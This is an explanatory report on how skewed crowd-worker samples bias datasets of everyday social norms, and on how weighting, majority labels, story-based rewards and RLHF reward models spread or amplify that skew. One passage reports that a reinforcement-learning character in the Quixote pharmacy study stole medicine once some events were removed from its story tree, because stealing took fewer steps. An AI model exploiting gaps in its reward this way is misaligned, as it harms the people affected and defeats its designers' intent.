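For each rule of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues asked a worker to estimate "what portion of people probably agree" with it, and to answer a similar question about the judgement of the action. The choices were almost no one, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90% and more than 90%. The instructions gave "ghosts exist" as an example of something people occasionally think, and "it's bad to deliberately hurt your pets" as an example of something universally accepted.

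These estimates of anticipated agreement can keep a minority opinion from being mistaken for a general norm. If one worker writes that looking at a phone during family dinner is fine, another can mark this as something only 5–25% of people think, which would fit the 19% in YouGov's poll.

However, the question does not specify which people. A worker in rural Alabama and one in Los Angeles could give different answers that are both accurate about the people around them. The question was also the only way for workers to show that they disagreed with a rule. A worker who thinks a rule is silly but knows that nearly everyone follows it could reasonably choose either end of the scale. So a low estimate may mean either that few people hold the view or only that the worker doesn't hold it.

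### Paying people to match each other

Economists can discourage people from giving their own opinions by paying them to match other people's answers. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, had participants rate how socially appropriate various actions were, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end of each session, the experimenters picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it that session's most common rating. Participants who expected others to disagree with them could earn more by ignoring their own opinion. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because people might have converged on it simply for being in the middle.

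The 199 participants rated how appropriate it was to divide $10 with a stranger in different ways. In one version, the person deciding had all the money and could give some away. In the other, both people started with $5, and the person deciding could give money to the stranger or take it. Keeping $8 and leaving the stranger $2 was most often rated "somewhat inappropriate" when it meant giving $2, but "very inappropriate" when it meant taking $3. The rating for keeping $6 also fell, from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate", when it meant taking $1. The ratings helped predict how other people divided real money, which suggests the ratings captured norms that affect behaviour.

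*Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that the ratings were much the same whether they came from the people dividing the money, the people receiving it or uninvolved observers. This is encouraging, because a stake in the outcome might have distorted the answers. But the experiment compared people in different roles in a game, not people who grew up with different norms.

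The main difficulty with crowd work is that participants try to match the other people in the session rather than the public. A 65-year-old worker might disapprove of phones at dinner and know that most Americans do too. If she believes the other workers are mostly in their twenties and don't mind, she can expect to earn more by rating phone use as appropriate. The better she knows the pool, the more closely her answer will reflect its skew. Krupka and Weber got almost the same ratings in Pittsburgh and Michigan, but both groups came from university participant pools, whose members probably have similar ideas about sharing money.

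Researchers could instead pay workers for matching the answers of a random sample of the public. The sample would need to rate only some of the items, as long as workers couldn't tell which ones. This would reward workers for knowing what the public thinks, but it would still require a random sample.

### Asking about people they know

Workers may know more about their friends and relatives than about the public. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used election polls to compare people's own voting intentions with their estimates of what percentage of their social contacts would vote for each candidate. In the American polls, contacts were adult friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances with whom they had communicated in the past month. Elections are useful for testing the method because the true result becomes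 known, which rarely happens with norms.

Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, repeated the comparison in the Netherlands and Sweden. The table shows the average error in predicted vote shares, in percentage points.

| Election | Own intentions | Social circles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, GfK poll | 3.3 | 1.6 | Galesic and colleagues |
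| US 2016, University of Southern California poll | 2.3 | 2.2 | Galesic and colleagues |
| France 2017, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 | Galesic and colleagues |
| France 2017, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 | Galesic and colleagues |
| Netherlands 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Bruine de Bruin and colleagues |
| Sweden 2018 | 2.3 | 1.6 | Bruine de Bruin and colleagues |

Asking about social circles beat the standard question every time, although the gain was sometimes tiny. But it did worse at predicting the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the University of Southern California poll, answers about social circles put Trump 3.9 points ahead in the national vote, which Clinton won by 2.1. In 2020, questions about social circles and likely state winners again beat the standard question overall but wrongly suggested that Trump would narrowly win the Electoral College (Galesic, 2020).

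The improvement could have several causes. Each answer adds information about people outside the sample, someone who is embarrassed to support a candidate may still admit that their friends do, and friends may influence how a person eventually votes. The first two reasons could also apply to norms. A worker might be reluctant to admit that she ignores her mother's calls but willing to report that her friends ignore theirs.

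None of these polls used a crowd-work platform. The American, Dutch and Swedish samples came from random recruitment, and the French one used quotas. Galesic and colleagues warn that if a sample is biased, its members' reports about their social circles will probably be biased too.

The earlier example of phone calls at the table illustrates how much bias would remain. In that example, 60% of under-40s and 30% of older people accept such calls, and the workers, 70% of whom are under 40, put acceptance at 51% instead of the public's 42%. If under-40s make up 70% of younger people's contacts and 20% of older people's, and everyone knows their contacts' opinions, the younger workers will report 51% acceptance on average and the older ones 36%. The average across all workers will be 46.5%, which halves the error from 9 points to 4.5.

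The more separate the groups are, the more error remains, from none if younger and older people had the same mix of contacts to all of it if they never mixed. Workers who aren't religious may know few people who are, so asking about contacts would probably do less to correct the pool's answers about religious customs than its answers about phones.

What people know about their friends can also be out of date. The Dutch Labour Party won only 5.7% of the vote in 2017, after doing much better in the previous election. People's own voting intentions, reported more than a month before the vote, suggested 10.2%, and their reports about their contacts suggested 14.0%. Perhaps many still thought of their friends as Labour voters. If so, workers might also report a norm that their friends have given up.

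### How people misjudge others

People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions and choices. Ross, Greene and House named this the false consensus effect in 1977. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought that most others would make the same choice they did.

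Some projection is reasonable, since one's own opinion is evidence about what people think. Projection is also hard to measure outside the laboratory. Galesic and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.75 between people's intention to vote for Trump and the share of their contacts they expected to vote for him. Part of this correlation may be projection, but friends also tend to have similar politics.

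In Social Chemistry 101, workers' estimates of what other people think varied slightly with the workers' gender, education and other traits. These differences are easier to interpret than differences in workers' own opinions. Men and women can hold different opinions and both report them correctly, but if they give different estimates of how many people share an opinion, at least one group is wrong, unless they have different people in mind.

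Because of projection, the pool's skew still affects workers' guesses about the public, but often less than it affects their own opinions. In the phone-call example, suppose that people who accept such calls guess that 50% of the public does, and that everyone else guesses 34%. The workers' average guess would be about 42%, compared with 41% for a random sample of the public. The pool's excess of tolerant people raises the average guess by 1.4 points, while it raises the share of workers who accept such calls by 9 points.

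Mistakes that most people share are more serious. Galesic and colleagues point out that people have no direct experience of the whole population, so they rely partly on second-hand information such as media reports. People in the University of Southern California poll put Clinton's chance of winning at 53% and Trump's at 43%, possibly because of media forecasts. A young worker in a city may rely on television to judge what retired churchgoers think about shopping on a Sunday. If many workers have seen the same programmes, they may agree with one another and still be wrong, and a consensus model would rate them as competent because they agree.

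Recruiting more representative workers would not necessarily correct such a mistake. The landlords in the 1972 study underestimated one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples, and a random sample of landlords would have made the same wrong guess. The researchers had to ask landlords about their own willingness to discover the error, and the makeup of the sample does matter for that kind of question.

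## Quotas and weights

When workers give their own opinions, researchers can correct for the makeup of the pool by setting quotas beforehand or by weighting the answers afterwards, so that some count for more than others. Both methods match the sample to the population on a few traits, such as age and sex. They work only if the workers in each group answer like other members of the public in that group.

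### How a platform fills a quota

Prolific offers "representative samples" of British and American adults. The standard version divides the population into 50 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity, such as white women aged 35 to 44. Every subgroup gets one place, and Prolific divides the rest according to census figures. Workers then fill the places mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. The quota fixes how many white women aged 35 to 44 take part, but those who spend the most time on the platform probably have the best chance of getting a place.

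The oldest age bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties could take all of its places. That would matter for questions about phones at family dinners, because people aged 65 and over were the least tolerant group in YouGov's poll. Prolific also acknowledges that the samples don't match the population on education or socio-economic status and can't fully represent people who don't use research platforms.

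Some subgroups are hard to fill. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can open them to people of any age. Prolific then calculates the sample's "accuracy", the share of quota requirements that the participants meet. In its example, 900 of 1,000 people match on age, sex and ethnicity, 80 match on two of these and 20 on only one. They meet 2,880 of 3,000 requirements, so the accuracy is 96%. But Prolific drops the age requirement first, so as many as 100 of the 1,000 people could be the wrong age. If the empty places were mostly meant for older people, the sample would be too young despite its high accuracy.

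Researchers can't keep adding traits to the quotas, because each one multiplies the number of subgroups. Five age brackets, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 150 combinations, and some of them contain very few workers. Prolific's largest American sample with quotas for both politics and ethnicity is 1,200 people, compared with 4,500 for the standard sample.

Several teams building datasets for language models have used quotas. Pei and Jurgens used Prolific's representative samples for all four tasks in their dataset, POPQUORN. Of the 1,484 participants, 459 answered questions about short passages, 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite, and the rest rated politeness or offensiveness. PRISM (2024), a collection of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies, includes samples matched to the British and American populations.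 The Community Alignment dataset (2025) records which chatbot replies people in five countries preferred.

Researchers who survey several countries also have to decide how much each country should count. If they average the answers of 1,000 people from India and 1,000 from Italy, Italians have about 25 times as much influence as Indians relative to their populations. Equal samples may be fine for comparing the two countries, but the combined average describes neither of them.

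A balanced pool also doesn't give every item a balanced set of raters. Suppose 40% of a pool is under 40, as in the public, and nine randomly chosen members rate each comment, about as many as in POPQUORN. Under-40s will be the majority of raters for about 27% of comments. These imbalances mostly cancel out in an average over all comments, but they can change the labels of individual ones.

A sample that matches the public's traits may still give inaccurate answers. Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, gave the same questions to nine opt-in samples and compared the results with 20 government benchmarks. The two least accurate samples were among the best matched to the population before weighting. Across the nine samples, estimates for Hispanic adults were off by 15.1 percentage points on average, and those for Black adults by 11.3.

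All nine samples also contained too many people who were active in their communities. On average, the samples overestimated the share of adults who had worked with neighbours to fix a local problem by 20 percentage points. Active people may well have stricter views on what neighbours owe each other, and a quota for age or sex wouldn't correct this imbalance.

The most accurate of the nine samples was also matched on traits such as political ideology and internet use. This probably helped, but Kennedy and colleagues point out that a survey can't measure a trait if its designers have set the result in advance. For instance, someone studying phones at dinner could match the sample on how often people use their phones, but would then need another source for how common phone use is.

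### Post-stratification and its cost

In the earlier example of phone calls at the table, under-40s make up 40% of the public and 70% of the workers. The simplest way to correct this is post-stratification, which gives everyone in a group a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Workers under 40 get a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.571, and older workers get 0.6/0.3, or 2.0.

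Suppose there are 100 workers. Of the 70 who are under 40, 42 accept such calls, as do 9 of the 30 older workers, so the unweighted figure is 51%. Weighting counts the younger workers' 42 acceptances as 24 and the older workers' 9 as 18, which gives 42%, the true figure for the public.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, give the general formula:

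estimate = Σ*N*ⱼ*ŷ*ⱼ / Σ*N*ⱼ

Here *N*ⱼ is the number of people in group *j* in the population, and *ŷ*ⱼ is the estimated answer for that group. The groups' shares of the sample don't appear in the formula, so it doesn't matter that so many young people signed up, as long as there are enough older workers to estimate their group's answer.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a small part of the sample. One older worker who changes her mind now moves the estimate by two points instead of one. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, the size of an equally weighted random sample that would be about as precise:

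effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The 100 weights (*w*) add up to 100, and their squares add up to about 143. The effective sample size is 100²/143, or about 70, so the 100 paid workers give an estimate about as precise as 70 equally weighted workers would.

Small groups make the loss much larger. If people aged 65 and over were 20% of the public but only 2 of the 100 workers, each of the two would get a weight of 10. The effective sample size would fall to about 38, and a fifth of the result would depend on two people.

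Researchers often report the design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one. MacInnis and Krosnick (2019), in *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, weighted a dozen opt-in samples and found design effects from 1.30 to 3.31, so 1,000 respondents would give an effective sample of about 300 to 770. The design effects would have been higher without the cap of 5 on weights. A cap keeps any one person from having too much influence, but it can leave small groups underrepresented.

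### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination of those traits, and enough workers in each. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and returns to the first if later adjustments have disturbed that match. According to Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, raking is the most basic of the methods it tested, and the Center uses it for its own surveys.

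Suppose 55 of the 100 workers have a degree, compared with 36% of the public. The table shows each group's total weight after each step in one pass of raking.

| Group | Workers | After matching age | After matching education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, with a degree | 35 | 20 | 12 |
| Under 40, no degree | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| 40 or over, with a degree | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 10 | 20 | 32 |

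To match age, the researcher multiplies the younger groups by 0.571 and the older ones by 2. This gives the age groups the right totals of 40 and 60, but people with degrees total 60 instead of 36. Multiplying the groups with degrees by 0.6 and the others by 1.6 corrects this but raises the under-40s from 40 to 44, so the researcher adjusts for age again. After a second full pass, the education totals are exactly right and the under-40s total 40.1.

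After the first pass, each of the ten older workers without a degree has a weight of 3.2, while each younger graduate has a weight of 0.34. The effective sample size is about 61, down from 70 when the researcher weighted only by age.

Raking matches a sample to the public on each trait separately, but it may not match combinations of traits. In this pool, older workers are more likely than younger ones to have a degree, and that is still true after raking, even if the opposite is true of the public. This error distorts the results only if education affects older and younger people's opinions differently. To reduce the risk, Pew Research Center also raked its samples to match the population on each pair of demographic traits, such as age combined with education.

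### Estimating who takes part

Researchers who draw a probability sample can weight people by the inverse of their known chance of selection. Propensity weighting applies the same idea to an opt-in sample, but researchers have to estimate the chances. They combine the workers' records with records that represent the population, then fit a model that predicts which of the two files each record came from. Each worker's weight is:

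weight = probability of coming from the population file / probability of coming from the sample

In the phone example, the researcher could combine the 100 workers with 100 records that mirror the public. The combined file would have 70 under-40s from the workers and 40 from the population records, so the weight for under-40 workers is (40/110)/(70/110), or 0.571 again. With a single trait, this method gives the same weights as post-stratification. The method becomes useful with many traits, because the researcher can use the model to find combinations that are rare among the workers without listing them in advance.

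In a related technique called matching, the researcher starts with a small file that mirrors the population, finds the most similar survey respondent for each person in it, and discards the remaining respondents. Pew Research Center matched respondents to a file of 1,500 records, so with a starting sample of 8,000 it discarded 6,500 interviews.

Both techniques need a file with every relevant trait recorded for each person. Government surveys cover age and education but not religion or political party, which come from separate surveys of different people. Pew Research Center used a statistical model to fill in the missing traits and create a "synthetic population". The resulting weights depend on that model as well as on real records.

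### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

A more ambitious method, usually called MRP, divides the population into thousands of small cells and uses a model to estimate the answer in each one. Wang and colleagues tested it on a highly skewed sample by asking Xbox users, during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, how they would vote. Of the 345,858 people who took part, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters in the election.

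They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008, which produced 176,256 cells. Many cells contained few respondents or none, so a simple average for each would have been useless. The multilevel model instead predicts an answer from a person's traits. For the phone question, it would look roughly like this:

chance of accepting = logit⁻¹(*α* + *a*(age) + *a*(sex) + *a*(education) + …)

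The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The baseline is *α*, and each *a* is an adjustment for the person's category, such as being 65 or over. The model assumes that the adjustments for a given trait follow a bell curve centred on zero, *a* ~ N(0, σ²), and estimates σ from the data. This pulls an adjustment towards zero when few respondents belong to that category. If a woman of 70 is the only respondent in her cell, the model can also use the answers of other women and other people her age. Finally, the post-stratification formula combines the cells.

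The raw Xbox answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. After adjustment, the estimate made the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points off Barack Obama's actual share of the vote. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points.

This is the best evidence that weights can correct a badly skewed sample, but it comes from elections, where researchers had data that nobody has for everyday norms. How people voted in 2008 strongly predicts how they voted in 2012, and exit polls recorded their 2008 votes alongside age and party for more than 100,000 voters. A researcher studying norms could ask workers how their parents felt about phones at dinner, but couldn't weight by the answer without knowing how the public would answer.

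### When workers differ from their own group

All these methods can fail if the workers in a group are unusual for that group. In the phone example, suppose that 45% of the older workers accept calls at the table, compared with 30% of older people generally. This is plausible, since people who work online may be more attached to their devices than others of the same age. The raw figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45%, or 55.5%. Weighting lowers it to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45%, or 51%, which is still above the true figure of 42%.

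The weights and the effective sample size of 70 are the same as before. The researcher sees a sample that matches the public on age and cannot tell that the result is 9 points too high.

Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in *Non-Representative Surveys*, call the broken assumption ignorability, which means that among people with the same weighting traits, taking part is unrelated to the answer. The assumption becomes more plausible as researchers weight by more traits. If the older workers were more tolerant only because they were better educated, weighting by age and education together would fix the problem. If the reason is something nobody measured, such as how much they like being online, weighting by the measured traits may not fix it.

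Bailey (2018) warns in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response* that weighting can also make estimates worse. Suppose that the older workers are typical but only 48% of the younger ones find calls acceptable, because careful workers have stricter manners than others their age. The raw figure of 42.6% is nearly correct, since the excess of young people and their unusual strictness almost cancel out. Weighting corrects only the excess of young people and lowers the figure to 37.2%, which is nearly 5 points too low.

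Bailey argues that researchers should design surveys to show whether participation depends on people's answers. For example, they could send extra reminders to a random half of the older workers. If those who answered only after a reminder minded phone calls more than the other older respondents, the older people who never answered might mind them more still. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, add a correction to MRP for samples where participation depends on people's answers. Such corrections generally need outside information on how common an answer is, which election results can provide but surveys of manners usually can't.

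Random selection protects against unmeasured differences too, as *Bit by Bit* explains, but only if the people selected respond. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for a January survey of its randomly recruited panel, counting everyone who refused to join, left the panel or skipped the survey as a nonrespondent. A survey like this also depends on weights and on assumptions about the people who are missing. Researchers can test whether it is still more accurate than a weighted opt-in sample.

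### Tests against better surveys

The most encouraging results are for political attitudes. Levay and colleagues found that most differences between MTurk workers and respondents to a national survey shrank after controlling for measured traits. This suggests that much of the skew comes from traits researchers can ask about and adjust for.

Goel and colleagues asked about 1,000 American MTurk workers 49 questions on topics such as abortion and taxes, and compared the answers with those from high-quality national surveys, the General Social Survey and Pew Research Center's polls. Raking made little difference, but MRP helped more and removed the errors of over 30 points. The adjusted answers typically differed from the national surveys by 7.4 points. The General Social Survey and Pew's polls differed by 8.6 points on 12 questions that appeared in both.

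Goel and colleagues conclude that a cheap opt-in survey can be accurate enough for many purposes. Theirs cost about three cents per answer, a hundredth of the cost of the General Social Survey. But the two national surveys used different wording, and one interviewed people in person and the other by telephone, so the gap between them doesn't show how well either represents the public. For a dataset of everyday norms, an error of 7.4 points could reverse the majority on any yes-or-no question where the public is split more evenly than about 57 to 43.

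Tests on factual questions are less favourable, though their correct answers are more reliable. MacInnis and Krosnick compared surveys with government figures on topics such as health, housing and shopping. Weighting improved accuracy in 73% of comparisons involving opt-in or mixed samples and reduced it in the other 27%. The probability sample was still the most accurate after they weighted all the samples the same way.

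Pew Research Center tested raking, matching and propensity weighting on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016. The best procedure removed only about 30% of the average error. The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political traits and evangelical identity to basic demographics reduced the average error by 1.4 points, while the complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. At a sample size of 2,000, matching alone did a point worse than raking.

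The extra traits helped most where they were closely related to the question. For measures of political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it by only 2.9 points, but adding the political traits brought it down to 10.6. They made little difference for questions about family composition and slightly worsened the results on personal finance. A researcher should therefore probably weight by religion for norms about Sunday shopping, while age is likely to matter more for norms about phones at dinner. Researchers have to ask workers about these traits when they collect the data, because the workers are hard to find later.

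Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 comparison of three opt-in samples with three probability panels. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and education, and all six samples were weighted the same way, but the opt-in samples still had more than twice the average error of the probability panels. The table shows results, in percentage points, from the four tests with comparable before-and-after or side-by-side figures.

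| Test | Measure of error | Opt-in, unweighted | Opt-in, weighted | Probability sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 49 attitude questions | Median difference from national surveys | 9.1 | 8.7 (raking), 7.4 (MRP) | – |
| MacInnis and Krosnick, 30 measures | Root mean squared error | 6.3 to 11.9 | 6.4 to 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Pew Research Center, 24 benchmarks | Average error | 8.4 | 6.0 at best | – |
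| Pew Research Center, 28 benchmarks | Average error | – | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The rows use different questions and measures, so they don't show that one opt-in sample was better than another. None of the tests covered everyday norms. Newer research has not overturned the general result. Langer lists eight studies, the latest from 2025, that found adjusting opt-in samples does not consistently improve their accuracy.

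### False traits and false answers

Weighting also depends on people reporting their traits truthfully. In the phone example, a 25-year-old who claims to be 60 gets a weight of 2.0 instead of 0.571, so their answer counts three and a half times as much as it should. The largest weights go to groups with too few members in the sample, and a few false claims can easily distort the results for such a group.

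Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that the average error in its 2021 opt-in samples was 11.2 points for people listed as aged 18 to 29, but only 2.6 points for those listed as 65 or over. Many supposedly young respondents answered "yes" to almost everything. They may have picked a recent birth year because it was near the top of the menu, or because they hoped to qualify for more surveys. Weighting their answers by age would not make them a better guide to what young adults think.

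The Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a test of three ways to remove such respondents before weighting, using a survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. The first used trap questions, such as whether people had ever visited the International Space Station, which 10% said they had. The second used a commercial screening service, and the third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a database of voters.

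Before screening, 7% of respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, which few honest people would do. The trap questions reduced this share to 1%, and the screening service reduced it to 2%. Matching people to the voter database raised it to 12%, because it removed many honest people who hadn't wanted to give their address. Asking workers for proof of identity when collecting norms could similarly drive away the careful ones.

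All three methods also slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, and their answers had partly cancelled out the sample's Democratic lean. Mercer found that removing bogus respondents still reduced error on most measures. Because errors can offset each other, researchers can't judge a correction by whether it makes a single result more accurate.

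### Why stories are harder to weight

Weights work best when many people answer the same question. Most rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 have an analysis from only one worker, whose rating of "bad" remains "bad" whether it has a weight of 0.571 or 2.0. Developers can give some workers' examples more influence when training a model, but that doesn't add the opinions of people who never saw the item.

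Weighting can also fail when workers write typical stories, because they choose what to mention. Suppose that only people aged 40 or over say grace before dinner, and that one in twelve of them, or 5% of the public, would mention it in a story. If 12 of 40 workers are 40 or over, there is a 35% chance that none of the 12 mentions grace. In that case, doubling the weight of every older worker's story still leaves grace at zero. This can't happen with ratings, because every worker is asked about grace.

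If one older worker does mention grace, a weight of 2.0 puts it at exactly 5%, but only by luck. Two mentions would put it at 10%. Weighting could also cause errors in a program like the one by Li and colleagues, which discards the order of two events if too few stories mention both. Counting one older worker's story as two could be enough for a pair of events to pass this filter, whether the pair reflects a rare custom or just that worker's odd habit or mistake.

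Quotas are more useful than weights for stories because they bring in people who may know different customs. These quotas needn't match the population. A researcher could recruit as many religious families as non-religious ones, or more people over 65 than a representative sample would include. The researcher could then list the events in the stories and ask a larger sample which ones happen at their own dinners. One story about saying grace is enough to put the custom on the list, and the researcher can estimate how common it is from the weighted answers to the second survey.

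## How skew passes from the data into a learned norm

Developers seldom train a system on workers' raw answers. They first turn stories into rewards or combine several judgements into one label. These conversions affect how much of the pool's skew reaches the learned norm, and some increase the skew.

### From stories to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, collects points for some of them and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most. Programmers normally set the points by hand. Quixote, a system developed at Georgia Tech, derives the points from stories instead, so that people who can't program can teach a virtual character how to behave.

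Quixote groups sentences into events and works out their possible orders, as in Li and colleagues' plot graphs. It then arranges the acceptable stories in a tree. Stories that begin the same way share a branch until their events differ, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete story. The character earns a reward for performing the next event on its branch and loses a point for any other action. Because the tree records the character's progress, it can't keep earning rewards by walking in and out of the same shop.

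Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested Quixote on a trip to a pharmacy, where a character has to obtain medicine and take it home. They scaled the reward for each event by its importance, which they defined as the percentage of stories that contain it:

reward for an event = 10 × share of stories containing the event

That share is a sample proportion, so it is biased whenever the storytellers are more or less likely than the public to mention the event. Suppose that 20% of people under 40 and 50% of everyone else would mention greeting the pharmacist. If under-40s make up 40% of the public, 38% of the public's stories would include the greeting, and the reward would be 3.8 points. If 70% of the workers are under 40, only 29% of their stories would include it, and the reward would be 2.9 points.

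A difference of 0.9 points can change whether the character greets the pharmacist. If the greeting takes three extra steps and each step deducts one point, the character gains 0.8 points overall under the public's rewards but loses 0.1 under the workers'. The character would therefore greet the pharmacist if trained on the public's stories, but not if trained on the workers'.

The rule works against rare customs even when the sample is perfect. An event in 5% of stories adds half a point, which is less than the rule deducts for one extra step. The share of stories also shows how often people mention an event, not how strongly they insist on it. Harrison and colleagues note that storytellers may skip steps they find obvious. They might leave out paying for the medicine, for example, although the pharmacist would object more to a customer who didn't pay than to one who didn't say hello.

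Neither test of Quixote shows what this rule does with crowd workers' stories. Harrison and colleagues wrote all 213 pharmacy stories themselves to control the test, so the rewards reflected their own idea of a trip to the pharmacy. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) did use 60 stories about a bank robbery from MTurk workers, but it scaled the rewards by how closely an action's wording matched an event's, not by the share of stories.

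The pharmacy study shows how much can depend on a single event. With the full tree, the character bought its medicine. Harrison and colleagues then removed one event at a time, to imitate cases where the software can't match a story event to anything the character can do. The character still behaved acceptably in most cases, but when they removed withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs, it stole the medicine, which took fewer steps than buying it. An event that no storyteller mentions would be missing from the tree in the same way.

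As in the earlier example of saying grace, a skewed pool makes such gaps more likely. Suppose a group is 13% of the public but 5% of the storytellers, and a fifth of its members, and nobody else, would mention a certain step. Each story has a 1% chance of including the step, so the chance that 40 stories all omit it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the group made up 13% of the storytellers, each story would have a 2.6% chance of including the step, and the chance that all 40 omit it would be 0.974⁴⁰, or about 35%.

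A step mentioned only once may still be lost, since Quixote discards sentences that don't fit into a group with others. The chance that at most one of 40 stories mentions the step is 94% with the skewed pool and 72% with the representative one, so a representative sample of this size would usually lose the step too.

Software can also drop events that workers did mention. In the robbery study, Harrison and Riedl varied how similar an action and an event had to be for the program to match them. At the strictest setting, only three versions of the robbery remained, and the police had disappeared from the character's plan. The program had failed to match their actions to the events in the stories, a problem that recruiting different storytellers wouldn't have fixed.

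### From judgements to labels

When several workers judge the same item, researchers usually store the majority's answer. In the earlier example of phone calls at the table, 42% of the public and 51% of the workers accept such calls. A majority of five people chosen at random from the public will say "acceptable" 35% of the time, compared with 52% for five workers, so majority voting widens the gap from 9 points to 17.

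The table shows how often the label would be "acceptable" with different numbers of raters.

| Raters | Drawn from the public (42% accept) | Drawn from the workers (51% accept) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 51% |
| 5 | 35% | 52% |
| 101 | 5% | 58% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 74% |
| 10,001 | almost 0% | 98% |

Adding raters makes the label more reliable only as a record of what most workers think. If most workers disagree with the public, a label based on enough raters will almost certainly be the opposite of the public's view.

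Where opinion is less closely divided, voting hides the bias instead. If 72% of the public and 81% of the workers judge an action acceptable, as in the earlier figures, large panels from either group would nearly always choose "acceptable".

Majority voting discards the minority's answers even when the pool is representative. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared people's own answers with the majority labels in eight rating tasks. In most of the tasks, the majority labels agreed poorly with a substantial number of raters. When people rated texts as positive or negative, the majority labels had very low agreement with about a third of them, more than 450 people. Some of these raters may have been careless, but majority labels give no way to tell them from raters with a different opinion.

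Checks on data quality can add to the skew. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that standard measures of agreement between raters favour uniform answers, because researchers can raise the score by removing people who disagree. Al Nahian and colleagues removed disputed sentences from their test, which would have had a similar effect.

### Keeping the whole distribution

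An alternative is to keep the proportions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts a hard label, which is a single answer, with a soft label, which records how the answers were distributed. The difference matters because of how models learn. For a yes-or-no question, developers commonly train a model to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

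Here *p* is the model's probability that the answer is "acceptable", and *q* is the target from the data. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A hard label of "acceptable" sets *q* to 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A soft label sets *q* to 0.51, so the model learns that about half of people accept phone calls at the table. That estimate is still 9 points too high, but training hasn't increased the bias. Average ratings, such as those in MM-SCALE, also pass on a bias without changing its size.

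Using the model can enlarge the skew again. If a developer needs a yes-or-no answer and takes the more probable option, a 0.51 probability of "acceptable" becomes "acceptable" every time. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Jury Learning* that when a model is trained on every rater's answer separately but can give only one answer per item, it makes the smallest total error by giving the largest group's answer. Keeping the individual answers therefore doesn't by itself protect smaller groups' views.

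The same thing can happen when a model writes norms. Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write rules of thumb for new situations by raising the probability of the rules that workers had written. If slightly more of the workers' rules approve of phone calls at the table than condemn them, a developer who always takes the model's most likely rule may see only approval. Randomly sampling several rules from the model would show that the workers disagreed.

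The practical gains from soft labels can be modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested them on Arabic comments that people had rated for sexism. Training on soft labels or on individual raters' answers had more effect on which comments the models and raters agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying the comments that divided the raters.

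Chatbot developers face another form of this problem because they often train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that if everyone's choices go into one reward model, each group's influence depends on how often its preferences appear in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that training on an unrepresentative group of contractors "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

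Suppose people choose between a reply that calls phoning at the table acceptable and one that calls it rude, and they pick the one they agree with. In a common kind of reward model, the first reply's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. The difference is log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, if the model is trained on the choices of the workers, 51% of whom prefer the permissive reply, and log(0.42/0.58), or −0.32, if it is trained on those of the public, 42% of whom do. The workers' preference is tiny, but a chatbot that picks the higher-scoring reply will choose the permissive one every time.

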